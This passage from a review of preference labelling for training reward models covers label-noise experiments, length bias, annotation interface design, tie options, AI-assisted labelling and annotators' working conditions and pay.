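Gao and colleagues also found that a higher β, which strengthens the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, did not protect the model and sometimes hurt it. Random error already keeps the policy closer to its starting point, so a stronger penalty makes this problem worse.

Larger datasets behave in a similar way. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their error-free versions, and performance still followed the same trend, though slightly less closely. The paper's theory predicts this trend for noisy labels only when the number of comparisons is larger. However, the Bradley-Terry model generated the errors, so the assumption behind the training was exactly true, which can't be guaranteed with real annotators.

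### Wu's corruption experiments

After the choice-blindness study, Wu swapped labels in HH-RLHF to find out how unreliable choices would affect a reward model. The training set had 160,800 pairs, and the 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels. Wu trained two kinds of reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, several times each, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels swapped at random.

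The average gap between the chosen and the rejected answer's scores shrank quickly as more labels were swapped. According to a fitted curve, the smaller model's gap halved with 16% of labels swapped and the larger model's with 33%. Under the formula for random error, the gap would halve at 25% for close pairs and 21% for pairs that split 84 to 16, both between the two results. Accuracy on the test pairs fell much less, by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%, where the model was guessing.

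Wu sees a hidden failure here, because a developer who checks only accuracy would miss it. Part of the result is harmless, since smaller gaps are the right response to less decisive labels and steady accuracy means most of the order was preserved. The share of confident wrong predictions also did not rise, so the models became unsure but did not learn the opposite of what people wanted.

But the drop in accuracy understates the damage. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 20.4% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Its accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, so about 12% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs. Errors in the test labels also make the drop look smaller than it is. If a share e of the test labels is wrong, independently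 of the model's own mistakes, the measured change in accuracy is only (1 − 2e) times the real change. If e were 24.5%, the upper limit implied by the agreement rate for HH-RLHF, a measured drop of 4.5 points would be a real drop of nearly nine.

A better test is to compare models trained on swapped labels with models trained on the originals. With five models of each kind, Wu could detect even the 10% swaps. With one of each, Wu detected them 64% of the time and detected 20% swaps every time. But a developer rarely has a model trained on labels known to be clean. Wu mentions a real case, a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that was found only through manual inspection, months after release. Fixing it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

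#### Close pairs and clear pairs

Wu then swapped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by the gap between their scores. Swapping the labels on pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. In the smaller model, the small-gap swaps changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs and the large-gap swaps only 23%, not much more than random swaps did. Wu concludes that errors on close pairs, where people are also least sure of their choices, are by far the most harmful.

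Wu's result is surprising because, under the Bradley-Terry loss, reversing a label changes the update to the model's weights in proportion to how much the two answers' features differ, so reversing the clearest pairs should usually do the most harm. Gao and colleagues also concentrated errors on close pairs in one condition and found no extra damage. The results may differ because Wu reversed every label in the group. An annotator who guesses on close pairs mislabels about half of them at random, whereas reversing all of them trains the model on a consistent but wrong pattern. Low-effort annotators could create such a pattern only if they shared a habit. The experiment should be repeated with guessed labels instead of reversed ones before anyone uses its result to decide which pairs to check.

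#### Choosing the best of many answers

To test whether swapped labels worsened the answers a user would get, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then used each reward model to select the answer it scored highest, a method called best-of-N sampling. The reward model trained on unswapped labels then scored the selected answers. When that model also made the selection, the average score was 0.335 higher than with random selection. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels grew and disappeared at 50%.

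For every reward model, even the one trained on pure noise, the highest score rose with the number of answers it had to choose from. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. It is unavoidable, because the largest of 64 random numbers drawn from a bell curve lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, whatever the numbers represent. A rising reward is therefore not evidence that the answers are improving. The experiment also can't detect bias in the original labels, because the judge was trained on HH-RLHF too. If those labels favour long or flattering answers, choosing such answers counts as a gain.

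#### Drift towards length

The correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% of labels swapped, and 0.29 with 30% swapped. It fell to 0.15 at 50%, where the rewards were nearly identical. Wu's main text describes a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but these figures are not comparable because only 0.39 is a rank correlation. Even at 0.29, length accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in rewards.

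The simple formula doesn't predict any drift, because random label errors should weaken every feature equally. A likely reason for the drift is that swapping 30% of labels leaves 160,800 pairs with about as much information as 26,000 clean ones. That is plenty for learning a simple feature such as length, but perhaps too little for learning to recognise a sound argument. If so, random error in a limited dataset can produce a bias that none of the annotators had.

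### Errors that lean do more damage

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random errors with errors that lean in one direction, at the same rates. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF after reversing labels either at random or according to length, in favor of shorter answers. The table shows how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly. Dr. DPO is a variant of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels.

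| Labels reversed | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy by one point, while reversing 10% by length lowered it by nearly twelve. If the chosen answer was originally the longer one in half of the pairs, reversing 10% by length makes the shorter answer the chosen one in 60%, a bias of the same size as in the running example. The individual figures are unsteady, since DPO did better with 20% reversed by length than with 10%. But at every rate and with both methods, reversing labels by length did more harm than reversing them at random. The method built for noisy labels even ended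 up below 50%, which is worse than chance. The accuracy of Cho and colleagues' own method fell more slowly but was still only 52.0% at a rate of 40%.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to show the opposite. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2's seven-level ratings of how much better one answer is than another. They replaced ratings with random ones in one condition and shifted them by one level in another, which they call systematic. Without added errors, the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 84.3%. Replacing half of the ratings lowered it to 75.7%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 53.2%. When every rating was shifted, the average was 84.6%.

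The shifts went up or down with equal probability, so they favoured no particular kind of answer and largely cancelled out. They also never reversed a preference, because a shift of one level can at most turn "slightly better" into a tie. The experiment shows that a reward model can be robust to annotators who use the scale inconsistently, but it did not test the effect of annotators who lean towards long or confident answers.

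### Why studies disagree about robustness

Some researchers count every label replaced by a coin toss as noise, and others count only reversed labels, so "20% noise" can mean that 10% or 20% of labels are reversed. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a rating with a random level, the new rating reversed an existing preference three times in seven. Their 50% condition therefore reversed about 21% of preferences, which is closer to Wu's 20% condition than to Wu's 50% condition.

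The choice of measure matters as much. Accuracy on test pairs changes only when the order of the two scores in a pair changes, so it can stay almost the same while the average gap between scores halves. The trained policy can also get worse by more than accuracy suggests. In Cho and colleagues' experiment with the smaller model, reversing 20% of labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy by 0.4 points. Another of their experiments reversed labels at the same rate but used a larger model, a different dataset and a related training method. There, the trained model's win rate against a reference model fell from 32.1% to 25.1%.

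A large improvement in the reward model can also lead to only a small improvement in the policy. Pan and colleagues injected errors into three datasets and tested a method for ignoring them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward model explained 77% of the variation in the true labels, up from 64%. Policies trained with the improved reward models scored only about one to five percentage points higher on safety tests. The comparison includes no policy trained on clean labels, so it doesn't show how much the errors had lowered the scores.

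Synthetic swaps also add to the errors already in the dataset. If 15% of labels were wrong to begin with, swapping 16% of all labels at random brings the total to about 26%. Uniform swaps spread errors evenly instead of concentrating them among tired or careless annotators and on difficult prompts, where real errors cluster. And because uniform swaps don't depend on the content of the answers, they can't reproduce an annotator's habit of favoring a certain kind of answer.

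Human labels can be worse than any amount of random error. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's choices between recordings of a simulated robot hand with the reward that defined the task. The choices contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. Guessing would have produced 50%, so if the difference isn't due to chance, people were judging by something else. They may have preferred smooth movements, or the reward may not describe what a person would call good. The researchers also added artificial errors to the labels for a different set of tasks, and their method performed worse as the error rate approached 50%. At that rate, random errors have removed all the information from the labels and can do no further harm, but people who consistently judge by the wrong feature can teach a model to do the wrong thing.

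Most of these experiments keep the test labels fixed while changing the training labels, which makes the damage visible. A developer's test labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels and share their habits, which can hide the damage. For example, the annotators described earlier pick the longer answer on 20% of items. On close pairs where 60% of careful judgments favour the better answer, a reward model that ranked by quality would match 58% of these annotators' test labels, and one that ranked by length alone would match 60%. The first model would match 60% of careful judgments and the second 50%, but a developer relying on the test labels would choose the second.

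## Designing the comparison task

Buying more labels doesn't remove a habit that annotators share, so it is better to design the task to discourage it. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) describes measuring preferences as an interface design problem first and a modelling problem second. Survey researchers have tested most of the design choices involved, but few people have repeated those tests with pairs of answers. Most advice on preference labelling therefore comes from surveys and simpler labelling tasks.

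### Wording the criterion

People give different answers about cigarette advertising depending on whether a survey asks if the government should "forbid" it or "allow" it. Survey research reviewed in *Annotation Sensitivity* found that wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts. Eckman and colleagues recommend using language that a 13-year-old could read and putting definitions in the question itself, because few people open a link. They note that the InstructGPT labelling screen put extra information for three of its questions behind links or pop-ups. They also warn that people who see only common examples tend to leave out uncommon cases.

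There appears to be no research on whether simpler wording improves labels. Simpler wording is still worth using, because a misread criterion can affect every label an annotator produces, and wording is easy to test. Survey designers ask a few people to explain how they understand a question before putting it in a survey. A developer can likewise ask ten annotators to explain what they think "helpful" means.

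### Measuring a preference or steering it

A developer can also change the question to get labels that fit the training method better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple game. Participants learned how a delivery vehicle on a grid gains and loses points, then chose between pairs of short paths. The researchers considered two assumptions about how people choose. Under "partial return", people prefer the path that collected more points. Under "regret", they prefer the path with better decisions. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it under partial return, but under regret, buying the ticket was a mistake even if it won.

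The table compares each change with a control group.

| Change | Target | People per group | Choices fit the target better? | Learned reward led to better play? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen displayed the relevant number | Partial return | 39–42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 42–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Participants learned to calculate it | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
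| Same lesson, then a different game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Question reworded | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The control group for the last change answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Rewording a question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers designed the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" for a third assumption, but it moved choices significantly towards the regret assumption.

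These changes can count as better measurement because everyone had learned the same points system, so the researchers could check whether training recovered it. There is no such standard for judging a poem or a kind reply. A better fit alone doesn't show better measurement, since annotators told to always pick the longer answer would fit the Bradley-Terry model almost perfectly. Even in the game, teaching people to calculate partial return improved the fit but worsened the result, which the researchers attribute to a technical difficulty in learning from such choices.

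A developer who rewords the preference question to fit the training method would need an independent check, such as whether the new reward model better predicts careful judgments made under the original question. Without that check, the case for rewording is weak. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that most language model training concerns single answers, where the differences between these assumptions largely disappear.

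### One judgment or several

Survey respondents consider each option more carefully when they answer a yes/no question about each one than when they tick all that apply, although yes/no questions can encourage them to say yes. *Annotation Sensitivity* tested a similar choice by randomly assigning 917 annotators to five screen layouts. Three annotators per layout judged each of 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The study then trained language models on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels from all five. Accuracy below is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it.

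| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
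| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Layout changed the models' accuracy by up to three percentage points. For offensive language, the model trained on one-screen labels did worst even when tested on labels from its own layout. For hate speech, no layout had a clear advantage.

In a 2022 experiment by some of the same researchers, splitting the questions across two screens lowered the share of tweets marked offensive, whereas it raised that share in 2023. With both questions on one screen, annotators in 2022 marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. On separate screens, the figures were 46.6% and 35.4% with hate speech first, and 39.3% and 33.8% with offensive language first. Layout clearly matters, but the direction of its effect is hard to predict. The researchers don't name a best layout and suggest using a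 mixture.

For preference labels, the agreement rates in *Safe RLHF* support asking about helpfulness and safety separately. But annotators in Hosking and colleagues' study seemed to let one quick impression influence all their ratings, and separate questions don't prevent that. The evidence moderately supports asking about accuracy or safety on its own screen. Developers still need to ask for an overall choice if they want to know how people weigh one quality against another.

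### Binary choices and graded scales

Comparisons are popular partly because people are poor at absolute judgments and can drift in how they use a rating scale. But a comparison can be harder than a simple verdict on one item. In Lian, Zhong and colleagues' *SoliReward* (2025), five annotators judged AI-generated videos for faults such as deformed bodies. They agreed on 77.3% of pass/fail judgments of single videos and 54.7% of comparisons.

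Most of that gap comes from the number of options. Kappa was 0.49 for pass/fail and 0.35 for comparisons, which implies chance agreement of about 55% and 30%. With three options, chance agreement can't fall below a third, so the comparison must have offered at least four. Pass/fail judgments were still somewhat more consistent, but they can't show which of two good answers is better, so they suit definite faults more than overall quality.

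There is little evidence on graded comparisons. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), agreement was about 7% higher, in relative terms, with a five-point scale than with a binary choice. Work quality also fell slightly more slowly over a session. Each group had only five annotators, so differences between the annotators may have affected these results more than the format did.

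Ou and colleagues tested six interfaces with 360 people, who judged text summaries and colour adjustments to images. They recommend showing several options at once and letting people rank them and mark how far apart they are. This collects more information per screen, but reading four 600-word answers takes ten minutes, so it is a reasonable choice only for short answers.

Asking annotators to rate how strongly they prefer a response is worth the extra click if the developer will use those ratings in training or to find close pairs for a second judgment. If the developer will reduce every rating to "chosen" or "rejected", a binary choice with a tie option is enough.

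### Ties and "don't know"

The task should offer "tie" and "don't know" as separate options. A tie means that the annotator compared the answers and found them equally good, which is information about the answers. "Don't know" means that the annotator couldn't judge them, perhaps for lack of knowledge.

Survey researchers have disagreed for decades about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Some think it lets people without an opinion say so honestly instead of making one up, while others think it gives people an easy way to avoid thinking. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) found that leaving the option out did not lower data quality. People who put little effort into the survey were especially likely to choose it, so offering it may lose some real opinions.

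Annotators' use of "don't know" and tie options varies with the task. In the 2022 tweet experiment, fewer than 3% chose "don't know", and the option didn't change the overall distribution of labels. Eckman and colleagues describe another study in which annotators flagged uncertainty more often in some kinds of text, and the trained model struggled with the same kinds. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs with two tie labels available. They used the tie labels often and still agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71.

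#### What a forced choice does to the scores

The case for a tie option depends on what annotators do without one. Let d be the difference between the reward model's scores for A and B, and let σ be the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Lian and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each answer, so the training penalty is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

which is lowest when d = 0. An annotator who has to choose and tosses a coin produces the same penalty on average. Random forced choices on true ties therefore act like any other random error, whereas a habit of breaking ties by length adds bias.

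By the same formula, an annotator who clicks "tie" on a pair with a real difference pulls the scores together as much, on average, as one who tosses a coin. A tie option therefore does no extra harm if it only replaces guesses, but it does harm if it replaces choices that annotators would have made with some thought.

A developer could settle this by randomly giving half of the annotators a tie option, finding the pairs they often call ties, and looking at the other half's forced choices on those pairs. If those choices match careful judgments well over half the time, the tie option loses information. If they split evenly, the option only removes noise, and if they depend on the answers' length or position, it prevents bias. Krosnick and colleagues' result doesn't resolve the question, because a survey respondent may have a partial opinion on a political issue, whereas an annotator may have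 no preference at all between two nearly identical answers.

#### Training on ties

Discarding ties also has a cost. According to *Reward Lightning* (2026), a study of video generation, standard Bradley-Terry training often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older models that give ties their own probability. In one of them, by Rao and Kupper,

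P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + νe^−d)

where ν is at least 1 and larger values make ties more likely. P(B preferred to A) has the same form with the sign of d reversed, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With ν = 1 there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. *Reward Lightning* uses a value of 5. Two answers with equal scores then tie 67% of the time. With a lead of two points, the better answer wins 60% of comparisons, ties 38% and loses 3%.

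There is moderate support for offering a tie option, mostly because of the problems that arise when annotators break ties by habit. Evidence from human labels is scarce. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from including ties but lists as a limitation the absence of human preference data with ties, which is expensive to collect. The developer should keep ties in the data and record how often each annotator chooses them.

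### Order and session length

An earlier item can change how people interpret a later question, and it can also serve as a contrast. A very hateful post, for example, may make the next one seem mild. One annotator for the *Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they became more sensitive to objectivity and gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores.

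Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), describes the decline as small in the experiment where annotators flagged fewer tweets as they went on. In the last two layouts in *Annotation Sensitivity*, annotators also applied each label less often when it came in the second half of the job. The share of tweets marked offensive fell from 59.0% to 54.4%, and the share marked as hate speech fell from 33.5% to 31.8%. The cause is again unclear, because these annotators had also seen the same tweets once already.

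Showing items in a different random order to each annotator doesn't remove order effects, but it prevents one order from influencing everyone in the same way. Random ordering conflicts with active learning, in which a program picks the next item based on what would most help train the model. The side on which each answer in a pair appears should also be random. Both steps are strongly advisable because they take almost no effort, though nobody has shown how much they improve preference data.

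*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tested whether labelling gets more careless over a long job by counting how many times in a row each of three annotators gave the same label. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Agreement fell fastest in the late batches, where two of the annotators also had more runs of at least five labels.

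Longer runs don't have to mean carelessness. If labels follow one another independently, the average run length is

1 / (1 − the sum of the squared shares of the labels)

If successive labels are independent, the average run of identical labels is 1.5 items long when three labels are equally common, and 1.8 when one label accounts for 60% of items and the others for 20% each. A change in the texts or in the annotator's standard could therefore lengthen runs as much as inattentive labeling would. Run length is a better test for clicks on the left or right answer, because shuffling the answers' positions keeps the expected shares equal.

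Moderate evidence supports limiting session length, but none of these studies identifies a safe number of comparisons per session. A developer can find one by showing the same pairs early in a session to half of the annotators and late to the other half, then comparing the quality of their choices.

### Written reasons

Asking annotators to explain a choice might make them think, but it also adds work. If they have to write a reason only after choosing "much better" or reporting an error, they have an incentive to avoid those options, just as survey respondents have an incentive to avoid answers that lead to follow-up questions. It is safest to ask for a reason after every choice or after a random sample of choices.

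Asking annotators to write before they judge may work differently. In the OpenAI summarisation project, annotators wrote down how they understood each summary before they saw the original post. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 people who completed an added step, meant to draw on their own experience, with 44 who didn't. The first group rated the items as more harmful on average (3.12 compared with 2.78), and their ratings varied more, though part of the extra variation may come from having more annotators per item.

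The step made the median session about eight minutes longer, but annotators spent no more time on the items. The step changed the ratings, but there was no sign that annotators read more closely. Because there is no right answer for harm, the study can't show which ratings were better.

*Same Words, Different Judgments*, a 2026 study of spoken and written answers, used sliders, then a choice between A, B and a tie, then an optional comment. Optional comments can reveal confusing items without adding required work to any choice. The case for requiring reasons is weak, because there is little evidence that doing so improves preference labels, and Wu's participants wrote fluent justifications for choices they had not made.

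### Rubrics

A rubric replaces a general question such as "Which answer is better?" with a list of specific requirements, following the survey advice to define terms inside the question. People can agree closely when each requirement is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), three pairs of annotators checked whether answers broke a particular rule and agreed on 88.9% of 90 judgments, with a kappa of 0.76.

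That agreement rate is higher than most for overall preferences, but the task was also easier. None of these studies had one group compare the same answers with a rubric and another without. Even if the rubric raised agreement, it might have done so by leaving out qualities that people care about but find hard to define. Whoever writes the rubric also decides which qualities matter, whereas annotators decide this themselves when asked for an overall preference.

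The evidence for using rubrics is moderate for requirements that annotators can check, such as whether an answer includes a safety warning, and weak for style or kindness. A developer can test a rubric by asking a separate group for their overall preferences on the same pairs and looking for conflicts with the rubric results. Many conflicts would suggest that the rubric is missing something.

### Showing annotators an AI's suggestion

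Some labelling screens show annotators a model's judgment to confirm or correct. This saves time, but survey respondents who see their answer from an earlier interview tend to say that it still applies instead of updating it, and annotators may likewise confirm judgments they should correct.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers attributed each figure to an AI, but they had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. They randomly varied whether annotators who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth would earn a bonus.

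Annotators who had to enter a correction accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The paper's abstract mentions the missed errors but not the accuracy. In a statistical model that accounted for annotators' characteristics, accuracy was about the same in both groups. Neither the bonus nor the first three figures had a clear effect.

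Accuracy was low, considering that annotators could have scored 57% by rejecting everything, since four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. They caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of the errors they needed to understand the reporting rules to catch. People who distrusted AI were more accurate, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. However, every group saw suggestions, so the experiment can't separate errors caused by the suggestions from errors caused by the difficulty of the task.

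#### Evidence instead of a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. One group worked without AI suggestions. A majority vote of that group was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

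The researchers then tested ten forms of help for people checking the uncertain sentences. People relied too much on the AI when the screen showed its verdict, explanation or confidence. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies about 85% on the 280 uncertain sentences if the rest of the method stayed the same. But as people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the most leading forms of help made them less accurate.

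Suggestions can also make poor labels look reliable. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw a language model's explanations agreed more often with the model's labels and with one another. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which errors were more systematic when annotators corrected suggested labels than when they worked without suggestions.

For factual checks, showing annotators evidence without a verdict has strong support. If the developer also wants to show a verdict, the annotator should record a choice first. Jain and colleagues note that this can reduce over-reliance. Neither measure stops annotators from consulting a chatbot on their own.

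None of these experiments measured over-reliance on suggestions for questions of taste, which have no correct answer that could show a suggestion misled someone. A developer can still measure how much suggestions influence choices by recommending answer A to a random half of the annotators and answer B to the other half. If 60% choose A when A is recommended and 45% choose A when B is recommended, the recommendation shifts the result by 15 percentage points, whichever answer is better.

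## Hiring, training and paying annotators

A well-designed screen makes careful work easier, but annotators also need the ability and motivation to do it. Developers influence both through whom they hire and how they train and pay them. Almost all the experiments on these choices used tasks with right answers, such as finding typos, so their results only partly apply to preference labels.

### OpenAI's procedure in 2020

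After annotators in its 2019 project had rewarded copied summaries, OpenAI worked much more closely with the next group, who chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Stiennon and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves and hired a few annotators to do the same. They discussed their disagreements, then wrote instructions for a larger group.
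2. They recruited that group through Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. New annotators completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some of these, they learned at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who reached a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with the researchers.
3. In the main job, annotators first wrote down what they understood from each summary, without seeing the post. They then compared the two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.
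4. About 10–20% of each annotator's items came from a shared pool. The researchers used these items to compare annotators and to show them where they disagreed with others.
5. The researchers occasionally did the task again to measure each annotator's agreement with them. They also ran a chat room and office hours, and discussed disagreements with some annotators by video call. They kept good annotators for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

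OpenAI paid annotators by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed. Hourly pay, feedback and regular contact all address known causes of satisficing. Feedback and contact can build annotators' ability and keep them interested. The minimum speed requirement, however, pushes annotators toward satisficing. The researchers found it useful to have annotators do a first reading before seeing the post, because it exposed ambiguities they might miss once they knew what the post said.

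When comparing summaries from one model, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, with a standard error of two percentage points. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, with a standard error of four points, so the annotators did not clearly do better. Over the whole training set, annotators' estimated agreement with researchers was 73%, well below the about 95% that researchers reached after discussion.

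The study can't show which step helped, because OpenAI introduced the steps together, tightened them as the project went on, and had no comparison group with different training or pay. The 2019 project is a poor substitute for a comparison group because its task and models also differed.

Some of the agreement may also come from selection. If half of the applicants agreed with the researchers on 65% of pairs and half on 77%, dismissing the first half would raise the average from 71% to 77% even if no one's labeling improved. To separate the effect of training from that of selection, a developer could randomly assign new annotators to receive feedback or not, keep everyone in both groups, and compare the groups' later labels.

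Training annotators to match the researchers suited OpenAI's purpose, because the project defined a good summary by the researchers' judgment. The same training would be a problem for a developer who wants to know what the public prefers, because it would teach annotators the researchers' tastes. It is safer for that developer to give annotators feedback only on points that anyone can check, such as an invented fact, and not on their overall verdict.

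OpenAI also watched for changes in the annotators' standards. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of an early model, and the researchers tracked how often annotators preferred each kind. The rates stayed roughly constant. This check takes little effort and doesn't require knowing which summary is better, but it can't detect a habit that annotators had from the start.

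### Working conditions in 2025 and 2026

Reports from the past two years describe much harsher conditions elsewhere in the industry. The most systematic figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States that the Communications Workers of America, a union, ran with the advocacy group TechEquity. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time without tasks. At $15 an hour for 29 paid hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the effective wage to less than $12 an hour.

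Many of these workers had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A time target can put hourly workers under some of the same pressure to hurry as a piece rate. 87% regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The figures are not reliable estimates for preference annotators in general, because the union campaigns for these workers and they do many kinds of data work.

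Specialists can earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys in October. But high pay does not guarantee steady work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows Katya, a writer who worked for Mercor, a company that sells training data. She had to install monitoring software, and each task took hours. Managers did not tell her who the client was or what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. Mercor then offered her a job rating chatbot conversations. The introductory call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep.

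Subcontracting further separates annotators from the developers who use their labels. Most data labellers are freelancers or have short contracts, according to an Agence France-Presse report that Casilli reproduces in *New Report by AFP*. GlobalLogic, a subcontractor that helps train Google's Gemini models, dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several had complained about pay. According to a WIRED article quoted by Slashdot, GlobalLogic's internal documents suggested it was using raters' work to train a system that would replace them. Earlier, in December 2024, Android Authority reported that GlobalLogic had changed its rule telling raters to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked.

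There is also some evidence of spam. In 2025 the magazine *Inc.* obtained internal documents about a Scale AI programme that trained Google's models. According to Futurism, experts were supposed to staff the programme, but *Inc.* reported that it had received spam and work from people without the required credentials. Scale disputed the story, saying it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery, as quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). Both accounts could be true if Scale received spam and then removed it. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider found publicly accessible Scale spreadsheets that marked contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". The spreadsheets do not establish how common cheating was.

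Companies have responded to such problems with closer monitoring. Monitoring software can confirm that someone is at the screen, but not that they are weighing the answers. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in European countries about tracking and identity checks on Outlier, a Scale platform. Scale rejects the allegations, and Popular AI (2026) reports in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* that regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

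Several of these conditions should lead to more satisficing, according to Krosnick's theory. Short time limits make comparisons harder, and annotators are less able to make them when they are poorly trained or the prompts are outside their field. Unpaid waiting and secrecy about a project's purpose probably reduce motivation. Thirty-six percent of the union's respondents believe they are training AI to take their own jobs, which probably reduces motivation too. The effect of job insecurity is less clear, because people who fear dismissal may care less about the data or work harder to keep the job. None of these reports compares label quality under different conditions.

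### What pay experiments found

Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. People who earned more thought their work was worth more, and so were no more motivated than those who earned less. But paying by quota, for completing a set amount of work, led to better work at a lower cost than an equivalent piece rate.

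Bonuses for good work have also had mixed results. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013), the size of the bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. But when people did two similar tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the bonus went up for the second task and fell if it went down.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They paid Mechanical Turk workers a base of $0.50 for one of four tasks, and some could earn another $1 by reaching a quality target.

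| Task | People | Did slower workers do better? | Effect of the $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 planted typos | 1,000 | Yes, 0.42 more typos per minute | 1.3 more typos found |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of images | 800 invited | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Better than any other payment tested |
| Copying out handwriting | 220 | No | No significant effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No | No significant effect |

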